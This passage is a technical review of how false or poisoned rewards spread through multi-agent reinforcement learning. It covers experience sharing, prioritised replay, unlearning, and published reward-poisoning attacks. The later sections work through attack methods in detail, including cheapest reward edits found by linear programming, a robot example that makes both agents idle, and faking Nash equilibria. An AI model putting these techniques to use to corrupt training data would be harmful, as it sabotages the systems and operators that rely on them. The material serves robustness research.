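An honest agent with a faulty sensor will usually relay a large false reward under this rule. In Pursuit, one of the test tasks, eight agents chase 30 evaders around a grid. An agent receives a reward of -0.1 for an ordinary step and 5 for helping to surround an evader. If the sensor reports a catch that never happened, and the agent's estimates are otherwise accurate, the TD error is 5. Three full-length episodes fill the list, and they contain at most 90 real catches. So even if every real catch produced an equally large TD error, the false one would rank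 among the top 150 and enter the other seven agents' buffers, unless errors in the agent's value estimates were also that large.

The threshold for sharing also falls as agents learn and their ordinary TD errors shrink, so smaller false rewards can pass. When a sensor fails constantly, however, its false rewards compete with each other for the same places in the shared data and displace true records that would have been worth sharing.

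Selective sharing also spreads the false record without the true records that contradict it. An agent that has taken B many times has learned that its reward is 0, so its true records of B have TD errors near zero and it does not share them. The record with the false reward of 10 has a TD error of 10, so the agent sends it to everyone. A receiver that has never tried B therefore gets only the false record. If the agents shared everything, it would get the true records as well.

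False records make up a larger share of the relayed transitions when the bandwidth is lower. If one in every 1,500 transitions is false and passes the sharing rule, false transitions make up one in 150 of those relayed at a bandwidth of 0.1 and one in 15 at 0.01. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that SUPER worked best in Pursuit at bandwidths between 0.01 and 0.1.

They also tested a rule based on the mean and variance of recent TD errors, partly because it might let through a whole cluster of outliers, whereas a quantile rule would admit only some. A sensor that fails for several steps in a row would produce such a cluster.

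A dishonest sender doesn't have to follow these rules. Senders calculate the TD errors themselves, and receivers insert whatever arrives. Only channel capacity limits how much a sender can relay. Gerstgrasser and colleagues suggest that future versions could use the receiver's TD error instead, since a transition with a high TD error for the sender may be of no use to the receiver. This would take the choice away from the sender, but a reward of 10 for B would also produce a high TD error in a receiver that has no experience of B or has learned that its reward is 0.

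SUPER can still improve learning when rewards are accurate. In Pursuit, the agents' total reward after 800,000 steps was 454.5 with the quantile rule, compared with 181.4 without sharing. In Battle, a fighting game between two teams, the sharing team's reward after 150,000 steps was 5.5, compared with −19.0 without sharing. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tried sharing every transition, equivalent to using a single shared buffer, and sharing a small random selection. Neither brought a significant gain over no sharing in Pursuit or Battle. The results in a third task, Adversarial-Pursuit, depended more on how long the agents had trained. Gerstgrasser and colleagues suspect that indiscriminate sharing also explains why Christianos and colleagues saw no improvement from their DQN version.

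The selection that makes sharing useful also favours false records. Random sharing would pass on a false record only as often as any other, but it seems to lose most of the benefit of sharing. Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not test false rewards, so the claim that selection favours them is based on how the rule works. In their main experiments, the receivers also used prioritised replay, so a false record's TD error would make the sender more likely to share it and the receiver more likely to draw it.

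### Priorities designed for noisy rewards

Several researchers have tried to stop learners from replaying unpredictable transitions too often. They designed their methods for noise, which recurs and often averages out to zero. False rewards may each occur only once, and an attacker can make them all err in the same direction and place them where true records are scarce.

Panahi and colleagues replace a record's own TD error with an estimate of the average TD error for its state and action, which a second part of the learner predicts from past errors. In the example with nine true records of B and one false one, when Q(B) is 1, the false record has a TD error of 9 and each true record has an error of −1. The average is 0, so all ten records have equally low priority. However, Q(B) is still 1 rather than 0 because the average includes the false reward. If the learner has no true records of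 B, the average is the false record's own TD error, so its priority is as high as before.

In a version of the 50-state chain with zero-mean noise in the final reward, the stripped-down prioritised replay did poorly and the averaging method did better. Schaul and colleagues' original method also did well, which Panahi and colleagues attribute to its importance weights and to drawing a small share of its samples uniformly. In a gridworld with a rare, heavy penalty for falling off a cliff, learners that used averaged errors had fewer sudden collapses in performance than the others. But when agents had to learn how to act in the chain, averaging did badly even with values stored in a table. Across four standard control tasks, no form of prioritised replay consistently beat uniform replay.

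Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, separate what a learner could still learn from what is simply random. Their learner, UPER, trains ten predictors together, each of which estimates the whole distribution of possible returns and not only the average. The priority of a record is

p = ½ log(1 + E / A)

E measures the uncertainty that more learning could remove. It combines the disagreement among the predictors with the squared distance between their average prediction and the target calculated from the record. A is the spread of the predicted returns, which more learning cannot remove. An action with very noisy rewards has a large A, so it gets a lower priority.

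Carrasco-Davis and colleagues first tested this on five actions that each gave an average reward of 2, with standard deviations from 0.1 to 2.1. Priorities based on TD errors led the learner to replay the noisiest action too often. UPER replayed the less noisy actions more and estimated the average rewards more accurately, nearly matching a learner that was given the true error of each estimate. On 57 Atari games, with results averaged over three runs, UPER had a higher median score than an otherwise identical learner that used TD errors.

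Carrasco-Davis and colleagues include the distance to the target in E because predictors can agree with each other and all be wrong, but this also raises the priority of a false reward, whose target is far from what the predictors expect. Suppose they have all learned that B gives a reward of 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, so the average is 1 and the variance, A, is 9. The false record has an E of 81 and a priority of about 1.15, while each true record of 0 has an E of 1 and a priority of about 0.05. With an exponent of 0.6, the learner draws the false record about six times as often as each of those true records. Under ordinary TD-error priorities, the ratio is just under four. UPER is good at choosing between noisy and steady actions, but in this case it is worse than TD-error priorities at choosing among records of the same action.

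A further approach, ReaPER, looks at where a record falls within its episode. Pleiss, Sutter and Schiffer (2025), in *Reliability-Adjusted Prioritized Experience Replay*, start from the fact that the target for an early step depends on estimates of later ones, which may be wrong. They multiply each TD error by a reliability score:

R_t = 1 − (sum of TD errors after step t) / (sum of TD errors in the whole episode)

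Both sums use absolute values. The last step of an episode always scores 1, because its target is just the reward, with no estimate. Pleiss and colleagues treat that target as exact. On three simple control tasks, ReaPER reached the maximum score 16.6% to 32.6% faster than ordinary prioritised replay. On ten Atari games, its median peak score was 22.97% higher.

A false reward at the end of an episode breaks the assumption behind the reliability score. Take an episode of four steps with TD errors of 1, 1, 1 and 10, where the last error comes from a false reward. The last step receives full reliability, while the first step's reliability is 1 − 12/13, or about 0.08. It would have been 0.25 if the last error had also been 1. The learner therefore concentrates on the false reward and neglects the genuine steps before it. Once it has fitted that reward, the last TD error shrinks, the earlier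 steps regain their reliability, and the learner can carry the false value backwards in an efficient order. Pleiss and colleagues prove that ReaPER's expected error is no greater than that of ordinary prioritised replay, but the proof assumes that errors in a step's target come only from later TD errors. A false final reward violates this assumption because it makes the target wrong even though there are no later steps.

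The simplest way to remove a false record's advantage when the learner draws from its buffer is to use uniform replay. According to *Endpoint Replay* (Panahi, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026), nearly every deep reinforcement learning algorithm that reuses old data already draws uniformly from the last million transitions. But prioritised replay still has new uses. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the formula of Schaul and colleagues to train language models. Uniform replay also doesn't change which records agents share. SUPER can be used with uniform replay, and its senders still select records by TD error.

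## How does a false reward spread to the other agents, and when does it die out?

A false reward can reach other agents by a direct or an indirect route. Other learners may draw the record itself, either from a shared buffer or from copies in their own buffers. They may also be affected by an agent that the record has misled, since that agent behaves differently and may pass on its Q-values or act on the same network as they do. Deleting the record closes only the direct route.

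### How many learners replay the record

The figures here are calculated, not measured. With the usual settings, a single DQN replays each transition 8 times on average. The calculation assumes n agents with the same settings, each storing one transition per step and making one update for every four of its own steps. All of them sample uniformly from full buffers.

In a single buffer shared by n agents, records arrive n times as fast as from one agent, so each record stays for 1/n as many steps. Each learner therefore replays the false record 8/n times on average, and the group replays it 8 times in total.

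Under relay, let c be the bandwidth. Every agent's buffer then receives 1 + c(n − 1) records per step, one from its owner and c from each of the others. This shortens a record's stay by the same factor, so each learner replays a relayed record

8 / (1 + c(n − 1))

times on average. With ten agents and a bandwidth of 0.1, that is 8/1.9, or about 4.2 replays per learner and 42 in all. If the agents relay everything, c is 1 and the result is the same as for a shared buffer.

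In the earlier two-action example, two replays of the false reward of 10 for B were enough to make a learner prefer B to A if it had no true records of B. The last column of this table shows how many of ten agents would reach that point.

| Arrangement | Replays per learner | Replays in all | Agents misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 8, for one agent only | 8 | 1 |
| One shared buffer | 0.8 | 8 | about 2 |
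| Relay, bandwidth 0.1 | 4.2 | 42 | about 9 |
| Relay, bandwidth 0.01 | 7.3 | 73 | nearly all 10 |
| One network for all agents | 8, by the one network | 8 | nearly always all 10 |

The last row describes parameter sharing, which Gerstgrasser and colleagues used as a fully centralised comparison for SUPER. Each agent acts on its own copy of the same network, so every replay changes how every agent behaves. This row is based on one update for every four steps the group stores.

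For a single false record, relay is much worse than a shared buffer. Lower bandwidth makes relay slightly worse still, because fewer new records arrive to push the false one out. The calculation assumes that the sender relays the record, which is likely under a rule based on TD errors.

SUPER's agents share only transitions they have just collected, so a false record travels one hop. If they also relayed a tenth of what they received to every other agent, each copy in a group of ten would lead to 0.9 further copies on average, and the copies would die out. In a group of twelve, each copy would lead to 1.1, and the copies would multiply. Because agents select transitions with high TD error, both figures would be higher for a false record until the receivers had learned it.

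Prioritised replay removes much of the protection a shared buffer gives. If each of the ten learners drew the false record 16 times as often as an ordinary one, as in the earlier example, it would replay that record about 13 times on average instead of 0.8. The record's priority falls as a learner fits it, but almost every learner will have replayed it twice before the fall makes much difference. This assumes each learner keeps its own priorities. If they share one priority per record, the first learner to fit the false reward makes the others less likely to draw it.

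The comparison changes when the fault is persistent. Suppose ten agents take B equally often and one of them has a sensor that always reports a reward of 10. On its own, that agent would settle on a Q-value of 10 for B. With a shared buffer, one in ten of B's records is false, so all ten agents settle near 1, level with A. Sharing lowers the faulty agent's value for B almost enough for it to choose A, but raises the other nine agents' values almost enough for them to wrongly choose B. If the sensor reported 20, all ten would prefer B.

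### How the consequences spread without the record

Agents that exchange Q-values can pass on the error even if the false record stays in one agent's buffer. In QD-learning, the agents' Q-values converge to those for the average of their rewards. The sensor that always reports 10 would therefore shift every agent's value for B by about 1, as it does in a shared buffer.

Many multi-agent methods also train separate policies with a shared critic, a network that estimates values for all of them. A false reward that distorts the critic affects every policy trained with it, including the policies of agents that could never have sampled the false record themselves.

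The error also spreads through behaviour. An agent that has switched to B no longer supplies new records of A, and agents that share its environment have to adapt to its new behaviour. But the agent that switched also collects true records of B, which can end the error.

### How agents correct a false bonus

An agent that overvalues an action will tend to choose it and so discover the reward it actually gives. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) calls this corrective feedback. It works well when the reward arrives immediately, as in the two-action task, because each attempt shows the learner the correct value.

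Sharing a buffer speeds up the correction of a false reward. A lone learner with a million-record buffer had to take B about 1,300 times to bring B's Q-value from 1.9 to below 1. If ten equally misled agents share a buffer of that size, true records of B build up ten times as fast, and each agent needs about 420 steps. The speedup is √10 rather than 10 because a learner's total draws of true records grow with the square of the time spent collecting them. Together, the ten agents make about 4,200 wrong choices, more than three times as many as the lone learner.

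Relaying true records between agents also helps, though less. An agent that expects 1.9 from B and receives 0 has a large TD error, so SUPER's rule would select that true record for sharing. The rule shares a correction only when the sender's own estimate was wrong. Once such errors are common, about a tenth of the corrections are shared at a bandwidth of 0.1, and each agent needs about 960 steps.

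Variety within the group also helps. *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* reports simulations of agents that give extra weight to outcomes confirming their choices. In larger groups, at least one peer was more likely to choose the alternative, which gave the others more chances to lower the value they assigned to the worst option.

Another agent's experience can't fully replace an agent's own. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of identical DQN agents on the same batches in the same order, but only one agent in each pair chose the actions. The other, passive agent generally did much worse across 57 Atari games. In about 12 of them, it strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew during training. Because the passive agent never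 acted on its overestimates, it seldom received data that could correct them.

The gap shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own actions, and it disappeared at 50%. In a buffer that ten agents share equally, each agent's own data makes up 10% of the total. Under relay with a bandwidth of 0.1, it makes up 53%. Relay may therefore help agents correct their own mistakes, even though it exposes more agents to a false record. The comparison is loose, since ten agents supply more varied data than one, and all the rewards in the experiment were true.

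### When correction fails

A steady supply of false records can outpace correction. Suppose the agents share one buffer and choose an action at random in one step out of ten. While they prefer A, they take B in about 5% of steps, so B's average reward exceeds 1 once false records of B make up about 0.55% of the buffer. Once they prefer B, they take it in 95% of steps, and false records must make up about 9.5% of the buffer to maintain that preference.

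When false records make up less than 0.55% of the buffer, the error dies out. Between 0.55% and 9.5%, the agents keep switching: they try B, fill the buffer with true zeros and return to A, then go back to B once the buffer has discarded most of the zeros. Above 9.5%, they stay with B. If one agent in ten is dishonest and writes only false records of B, it supplies 10% of the buffer, which is just enough to keep the others on B.

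Correction also stops when a learner trains on fixed data, because no new records arrive. Ostrovski and colleagues found that such training can harm even a good agent whose data is accurate. They froze a trained agent's policy and trained a copy of the agent on the data that the frozen policy went on producing. The copy began with identical weights, yet its performance fell quickly in all but the easiest games. When they froze the replay buffer instead, the copy's performance also fell, but more slowly. In the original pairs, training the passive agent more often on the same data made it worse.

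False Q-values are slow to correct in states that agents rarely reach. Suppose a misled agent reaches the choice between A and B only once in 10,000 steps. It would need about 13 attempts at B to bring B's Q-value below 1, which would take about 130,000 steps. Throughout that time, the inflated value would continue to affect the values of the states that lead there.

Kumar and colleagues show that replay can prolong such errors even when every reward is true. In their example, each episode starts at the root of a seven-state tree and ends with a reward at a leaf. The learner visits each leaf less often than the root, yet the values higher up depend on the leaf values. When the learner approximates its values, frequent updates near the root can also make correct values elsewhere wrong.

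For a family of tasks with 2^H states, Q-learning with a replay buffer can provably need a number of fitting rounds that grows as γ^(−H), if it converges at all. This growth is exponential in H but can be slow. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and about a million states, H is 20 and γ^(−H) is only about 8, so the number of rounds is still small, ignoring constants.

The DisCor algorithm gives less weight to transitions whose next-state value is probably wrong. On a set of robotic manipulation tasks, it reached a final success rate 50% higher than a standard learner's. DisCor should also slow the spread of an inflated value to earlier states. But a false reward on the last step of an episode would keep its full weight, because that step has no next-state value that could be wrong.

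If B breaks the robot that tries it, the record of the accident comes too late for that robot and can help only those that have not yet acted. With relay at a bandwidth of 0.1, about nine robots in ten could come to prefer B, and several might try it before receiving the first report.

All of this depends on the environment supplying true rewards. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) studies a store that receives none, where a language-model agent writes its own conclusions and later retrieves them. Errors either cleared or took over the store, and they took over in 85% of the runs with frontier models. The experimenters had predicted less than half. The agent never deletes anything from this store, whereas a replay buffer eventually discards a false record and receives new rewards from outside.

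### Why a false penalty lasts longer

An agent corrects a false bonus by pursuing it, but a false penalty keeps the agent away from the evidence that would correct it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this avoidance the hot stove effect and suggest it explains why people and organisations seem averse to risk and change.

*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that the effect occurs even when a learner doesn't avoid an option completely. In the paper's example, a learner samples twice from an option whose true average payoff is zero. If the two payoffs average above zero, the learner takes ten more samples, and otherwise only one more. A first average of +1 shrinks to an expected 1/6, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3. If payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, the final estimate is 0.141 too low on average,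 and 58.7% of learners end with an estimate below zero.

Denrell proves that the average is biased downward for any payoff distribution, provided a better first impression always leads to more samples. The bias fades as samples accumulate, so a false penalty isn't permanent if agents keep exploring.

The two-action task shows how much longer the effect of a false reward can last than the record itself. Suppose a learner has replayed a false record 8 times, the buffer has since discarded that record, and the buffer holds no true records of the same action. If the false record gave B a reward of 10, B's Q-value will have risen to 5.7, and it takes 17 replays of true records of B to bring it below A's. If the false record gave A a reward of −10, A's Q-value will have fallen to −5.3, and it takes 18 replays of true records of A to bring it back above B's.

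The false bonus and the false penalty are about equally large, but the learner gathers evidence against them at very different rates. If it explores in 1% of its steps, it corrects the bonus after about 2,100 steps and the penalty after about 30,000. Without exploration, it never corrects the penalty.

Other agents can supply the missing evidence. If only one agent has learned the false penalty, the others keep adding true records of A to the shared buffer, and the misled agent will draw them. SUPER's rule would not share those records, but selecting by the receiver's TD error would favour them. If all ten agents avoid A, they have to rely on exploration to try it again. Pooling the results in one buffer would cut the 30,000 steps to about 9,500 per agent.

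Group experiments suggest that just seeing what others choose can help. In *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, Toyokawa and Gaissmaier (2022) simulated groups of ten reinforcement learners choosing between a safe option with a reward of 1 and a risky one with an average reward of 1.5. In the long run, lone learners came to prefer the safe option when α(β + 1) exceeded 2, where α is the learning rate and β measures how strongly the learner favours the option it values more.

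When the learners sometimes copied each other's choices, without seeing the payoffs, more of them kept choosing the risky option, because copying led them to try it again after a bad result. Strong conformity could instead keep the group on the worse choice. Experiments with 585 people matched the model's main predictions. The low payoffs in this study were genuine, but a false penalty would deter learners from the better option in the same way.

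### Removing what the agents have learned

Deleting a false record doesn't change the Q-values. If someone knows the true reward, they can correct the record and deliberately replay it, then replay the steps that lead to it. Under relay, every agent that had learned from a copy would need the same correction.

Rollback restores the learners to a checkpoint saved before the false reward arrived. Operators must know when it arrived, and the agents lose everything they have learned since then. Restoring only the agent that recorded the reward isn't enough if others have replayed it or taken on that agent's Q-values. The operators must also remove the false record from every buffer, or the restored agents may learn it again. They can keep the true records collected by misled agents, which include the best evidence of B's true reward.

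Retraining from scratch on the remaining records removes the false record's direct influence, but the agents might have collected different records if they had never learned from it. *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2026) sets a stricter standard. After an episode is deleted, the learner's output must have the same probability distribution as if a harmless dummy episode had taken its place from the start. The paper lists removing poisoned interactions as one use.

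Nguyen-Tang and Arora's algorithm adds noise to its running totals, so that replacing one episode changes the distribution of its output by no more than a chosen amount ρ. Most deletions then need little recomputation. On average, a deletion takes about ρ√(ln T) times as much computation as retraining, where T is the number of episodes. With a million episodes and a ρ of 0.01, that is about 3.7%, ignoring constants. A smaller ρ reduces the computation, but the learner loses more reward during training, and they prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. The algorithm works only for tasks small enough to store in tables.

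*TrajDeleter* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents an approximate method for neural networks that learn from fixed datasets. The method lowers the Q-values for the unwanted trajectories (recorded sequences of steps) and raises them for the rest. It then trains the agent further to bring its values on the remaining data back towards the original agent's. This took about 1.5% of the time needed to retrain from scratch.

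The unlearning method was also tested on poisoned data, in which the recorded actions had been altered in 1% or 5% of the trajectories. Poisoning reduced average returns by 37.0%, 7.0% and 18.8% on three simulated robots. After unlearning, returns were within 2% of those of agents trained on clean data. The results are encouraging, but the test didn't include false rewards. Lowering Q-values would help to remove a false bonus, but it would make the error from a false penalty worse.

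In *Reinforcement Unlearning*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2023) want an agent to forget an entire training environment, usually for privacy, and they define forgetting as performing badly there. In a grid world, one of their methods raised the average number of steps the agent needed from 19.34 to 55.8 and lowered its reward from −44 to −273.5. Retraining without that environment left performance in it almost unchanged, because the agent could apply what it had learned elsewhere. Ye and colleagues count this as a failure to forget, but it would be a success for someone removing a false reward, who wants the agent to act well in the affected states.

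Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2023), in *Policy Resilience to Environment Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning*, repair a poisoned policy without identifying the bad records. Their attacker changes how the training environment responds to actions, for example by altering the slopes in a grid world. Recovery has three stages:

1. In preparation, agents in separate environments help a server to train a model of how such environments behave. The server tunes the model to adapt quickly to a new environment.
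2. In diagnosis, the poisoned agent takes this model and adjusts it using a few episodes from the environment where it will work.
3. In recovery, the agent uses the adjusted model to imagine trajectories and improve its policy.

In the grid world with ten agents, the agents regained good performance within two episodes when the attacker had poisoned one or five of their environments. When the attacker had poisoned all ten, they recovered only slightly more slowly and less fully, while a simpler version that averaged the agents' models failed completely. In a pole-balancing task with all ten environments altered, agents regained nearly the maximum score of 500 within ten episodes. Agents that used the same learning method but tried to recover alone did worse than agents that didn't try to recover.

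The method doesn't directly address false rewards. Its shared model predicts only the next state, so false rewards can't corrupt that model, but the recovery stage assumes a known reward function. The method also assumes the server and the exchanges between agents are secure. With a trustworthy reward function, operators could also recompute the rewards in the buffer. Without a trustworthy reward function, the agents would simulate accurate trajectories but assign them the wrong rewards.

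## What can be achieved by editing rewards in a dataset that all agents learn from?

Someone who can edit every reward in a fixed dataset can make all the agents that learn from it adopt almost any joint behaviour, provided the data holds enough records of every combination of actions. This works because the agents never collect true records that would correct the false rewards. Theorists can also calculate the smallest edits needed. Their results mostly concern small games and assume far more access than a single faulty or dishonest agent would have.

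### Dominant actions and Nash equilibria

In a Markov game, several agents act at the same time. Their combined actions, called the joint action, determine what happens next, and each agent receives its own reward. An agent's best choice may therefore depend on what the others do.

An action is dominant if it is the agent's best choice whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium, which is a weaker condition, is a combination of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Two drivers meeting on a narrow road are at a Nash equilibrium if both keep left, and at a different one if both keep right. Neither action is dominant, because each driver's best choice depends on the other's. An attacker who creates one equilibrium among several can't be sure that the agents will settle on it.

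*Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by making the target action strictly dominant for every agent. The attacker sees the whole dataset, while each agent sees everyone's recorded actions but only its own rewards. The attacker picks a target action for each agent in each state and edits the rewards before training begins. It doesn't need to know the learning algorithm, only that agents will play strictly dominant actions when these exist.

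The following game from the paper shows why attackers who target each learner separately misjudge how much they must change the rewards. In each cell, the first number is agent 1's reward and the second is agent 2's.

| | Agent 2 takes action 1 | Agent 2 takes action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 takes action 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Agent 1 takes action 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the attacker wants both agents to take action 1. That action is already dominant, since it gives an agent a reward of 3 instead of 2 if the other agent takes action 1, and 1 instead of 0 if the other takes action 2. The attacker therefore does not need to edit any rewards.

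An attacker who treats each agent as a lone learner ignores the other agent's action. Action 1 then seems to yield a reward of sometimes 3 and sometimes 1, while action 2 yields sometimes 2 and sometimes 0. Suppose the dataset has nine records of each combination in which the actions differ, and one of each combination in which they match. For both agents, action 1 then averages 1.2 and action 2 averages 1.8. Closing that gap over ten records of each action would require changing the rewards by at least 6 per agent, or 12 in total, even though no change is necessary.

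### Calculating the cheapest edits

Wu and colleagues measure cost by adding up the sizes of all the changes to the rewards. They find the minimum with a linear program, a standard method for minimising a cost subject to linear constraints. In a one-step game, the main constraint is

R_i(target action, others' actions) ≥ R_i(alternative action, others' actions) + ι

R_i is the average of agent i's rewards after editing, and ι is a small margin that makes the dominance strict. The constraint must hold for every agent, every alternative and every combination of the others' actions. The edited rewards must also stay in the range −b to b.

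Suppose two warehouse robots can each carry boxes or idle, with these true rewards:

| | Robot 2 carries | Robot 2 idles |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 carries | 4, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Robot 1 idles | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

Carrying is dominant, but the attacker wants both robots to idle. When the other robot carries, idling pays 3 less than carrying, and when the other idles, it pays 2 less. With a margin of 0.1, the attacker must change those differences by 3.1 and 2.1. One of the cheapest solutions lowers only the rewards for carrying:

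| | Robot 2 carries | Robot 2 idles |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 carries | 0.9, 0.9 | −0.1, 1 |
| Robot 1 idles | 1, −0.1 | 0, 0 |

The edits change each robot's rewards by a total of 5.2, or 10.4 for both robots, if the dataset has one record of each combination. With 100 records of each, the total is 1,040. Robots that learn from this dataset will both idle and earn 0 instead of 4. The attacker left the rewards for joint idling unchanged, so the rewards the robots receive will match those in the dataset.

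The total change to the rewards doesn't show how many records are false, because the attacker could change every relevant reward a little or a few of them a lot. If rewards can range from −5 to 5, editing 130 of the 800 stored rewards would be enough, with the same total change.

In tasks with several steps, the constraints apply to Q-values, because editing a late reward also changes the values of earlier actions. The linear program includes the backward calculation of these values from the last step to the first.

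### How records and uncertainty raise the price

When careful learners have only a few records of a joint action, they allow for error by treating its average reward as the middle of a range that extends ρ on either side. To control every learner whose beliefs fit the data, the attacker must make the target action's lowest plausible value exceed the highest plausible value of each alternative, which adds 2ρ to every gap.

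If ρ is 0.5 when the robots' dataset has 100 records of each combination, and shrinks with the square root of the number of records, uncertainty raises the cost from 1,040 to 1,440, or by 38%. With 10,000 records of each combination, uncertainty adds only about 4%, but the total cost is 108,000. More data therefore lowers the attack's cost per record but raises its total cost.

If the data is too sparse, the attack may be impossible within the allowed range of rewards. Wu and colleagues prove that an attack exists when the dataset has at least about

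(H + 1)² ln(HSM / δ)

records of every joint action in every state at every step, if the margin is very small. H is the number of steps, S the number of states, M the number of joint actions, and δ the allowed chance that the learners' ranges are wrong. If δ is 0.05, the one-step robot game needs 18 records of each joint action. A ten-step version with 100 states needs about 1,370 of each, or 5.5 million in all. This is a sufficient condition, so fewer records may be enough.

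If even one joint action is missing from the dataset, editing rewards cannot control every possible learner. The attacker has no record of that action to edit, and a learner could assume any reward for it. An attacker who could also insert records could add the missing action.

The total change to the rewards can grow exponentially with the number of agents. With ten agents and two actions each, each agent's target action must beat the alternative in 512 comparisons, or 5,120 across all agents. However, a dataset that covers every joint action also grows exponentially. In the paper's two-action game that requires the largest total change, the average change per stored reward is about half the full range of rewards, regardless of the number of agents.

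### Faking a Nash equilibrium

An attacker does not always need to make an action dominant. *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) studies two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In these games, a pair of actions played with certainty is the only Nash equilibrium if and only if each player would do strictly worse by switching alone. The attacker can therefore ignore combinations in which both players depart from the target pair.

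In the paper's rock-paper-scissors example, the attacker wants both players always to choose rock. The dataset needs to cover only the five combinations in which at least one player chooses rock, and here it has one record of each. The attack that changes the rewards least raises player 1's reward for playing rock against paper from −1 to 0.01 and lowers the reward for playing paper against rock from 1 to −0.01. Rock now appears to beat paper narrowly, so neither player would gain by switching from rock. The two edits change the rewards by a total of 2.02, compared with 4 if every relevant reward were set to its extreme value.

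Making rock dominant would require all nine combinations and cost at least 4.02, counted in the same way. Rock would also have to do better against paper than scissors does.

Wu and colleagues also compare the methods on matching pennies, where player 1 wins if both players choose the same side of a coin. The rewards are random but average 0.5 for a match and −0.5 otherwise. With 100 records of each combination of choices, making both players choose heads required changing rewards by an average total of 99.47 for the equilibrium attack and 198.38 for the dominance attack. This difference, unlike the one in rock-paper-scissors, may come from how the changes are counted. Raising player 1's average reward for heads against tails to just over 0.5 makes heads both dominant and the only equilibrium. That is a change of about 1 per record of that combination if a single number represents both players'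 rewards, and 2 if each player's reward counts separately.

In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, each player chooses each move at random a third of the time. An attacker generally can't fake a mixed equilibrium like this by editing noisy data, because the exact probabilities depend on the exact rewards, and any remaining uncertainty about the rewards is consistent with slightly different games that have different probabilities. *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) shows that if players receive an exact table of rewards instead of estimating it, the attacker can edit the table to create a mixed equilibrium, provided both players mix the same number of actions. Wu and colleagues point out that players who expect a mixed equilibrium may become suspicious if they find a pure one, in which no player randomizes, so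 faking an equilibrium through data could give the attacker away.

A reward of 0.01 would also look odd in rock-paper-scissors. In *The Game Changer Problem*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) require every edited reward to come from a fixed set of ordinary values. Two values are enough to create a strictly dominant action for any number of players, and three are enough to create a unique pure equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game. Their algorithm finds the exact smallest change needed.

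In rock-paper-scissors, an attacker who edits the reward table must change the rewards by a total of 4 if limited to −1, 0 and 1, compared with 2.02 if any value is allowed. This limit matters much less in a dataset, because learners average the records. With 100 records of each combination of moves, the attacker could reverse 51 losses of rock to paper and 51 wins of paper over rock. That changes the rewards by a total of 204, compared with 202 without the limit. Anyone who knows the rules could spot the reversed results, but such edits might look ordinary in a game with random rewards.

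An attacker who is also a player may need to falsify only its own rewards. In a small game from *Inception* (2024), the victim expects the attacker to choose its left-hand action, and the attacker earns 0. False rewards make the attacker appear to prefer the right-hand action, so the victim changes its choice. The attacker then chooses left and earns 5. The victim's own rewards are all true. This kind of deception depends on the victim learning the attacker's rewards, so it would be harder if the shared dataset showed each agent only its own rewards.

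### Attacks while the agents are still learning

An attacker who edits a fixed dataset only has to alter the rewards once. When agents learn from a live environment, each new reward could reveal the deception, so the attacker may have to keep altering rewards to hide it.

*Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (2021) shows how an attacker can keep the total cost down in repeated one-step games. The attacker leaves the target's payoffs unchanged, as in the single-learner test of Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, and changes the payoffs of the alternatives so that the target is strictly dominant. The method works on players that use no-regret algorithms, which do nearly as well on average as the best fixed action in hindsight. These players choose the alternatives less and less often, so the total cost grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

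Changing rewards alone can fail in games with several steps. In *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Lai (2023) study an attacker who sits between the agents and the environment and can change rewards, actions or both. They call an attack efficient and successful if the total tampering and the number of times the agents depart from the target both grow more slowly than the number of steps. They prove that if the altered average rewards must stay between 0 and 1, an attacker who changes only rewards sometimes can't achieve this, even with full knowledge of the game.

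Their example is a two-step game in which two agents can cooperate or defect, and the attacker wants both to defect every time. The agents always receive the same rewards. Joint defection on the first step gives a reward of 0.2, then leads to a poor state with probability 0.9 and a good one with probability 0.1. If either agent cooperates on the first step, those probabilities reverse. Joint defection on the second step gives a reward of 0.1 in the poor state and 0.9 in the good one.

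An agent that defects with its partner on both steps expects 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.38. If it alone cooperates on the first step, it earns 0.5 immediately and expects 0.82 on the second. The attacker can cut the 0.5 no lower than 0, which still leaves 0.82, more than the 0.38 from defecting. The attacker must therefore raise the first-step reward for joint defection by at least 0.44 per agent in every episode, even when the agents are already doing what the attacker wants. Changing each second-step reward by up to 0.1 as well would lower the required increase only to 0.28. Larger changes on the second step would also have to continue indefinitely.

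Changing only the rewards works if the target's rewards are high enough for the attacker to punish alternatives. The attacker must be able to lower an alternative's immediate reward by more than an agent could gain on all later steps by choosing it. In long tasks, this requires rewards to vary little compared with the target's reward.

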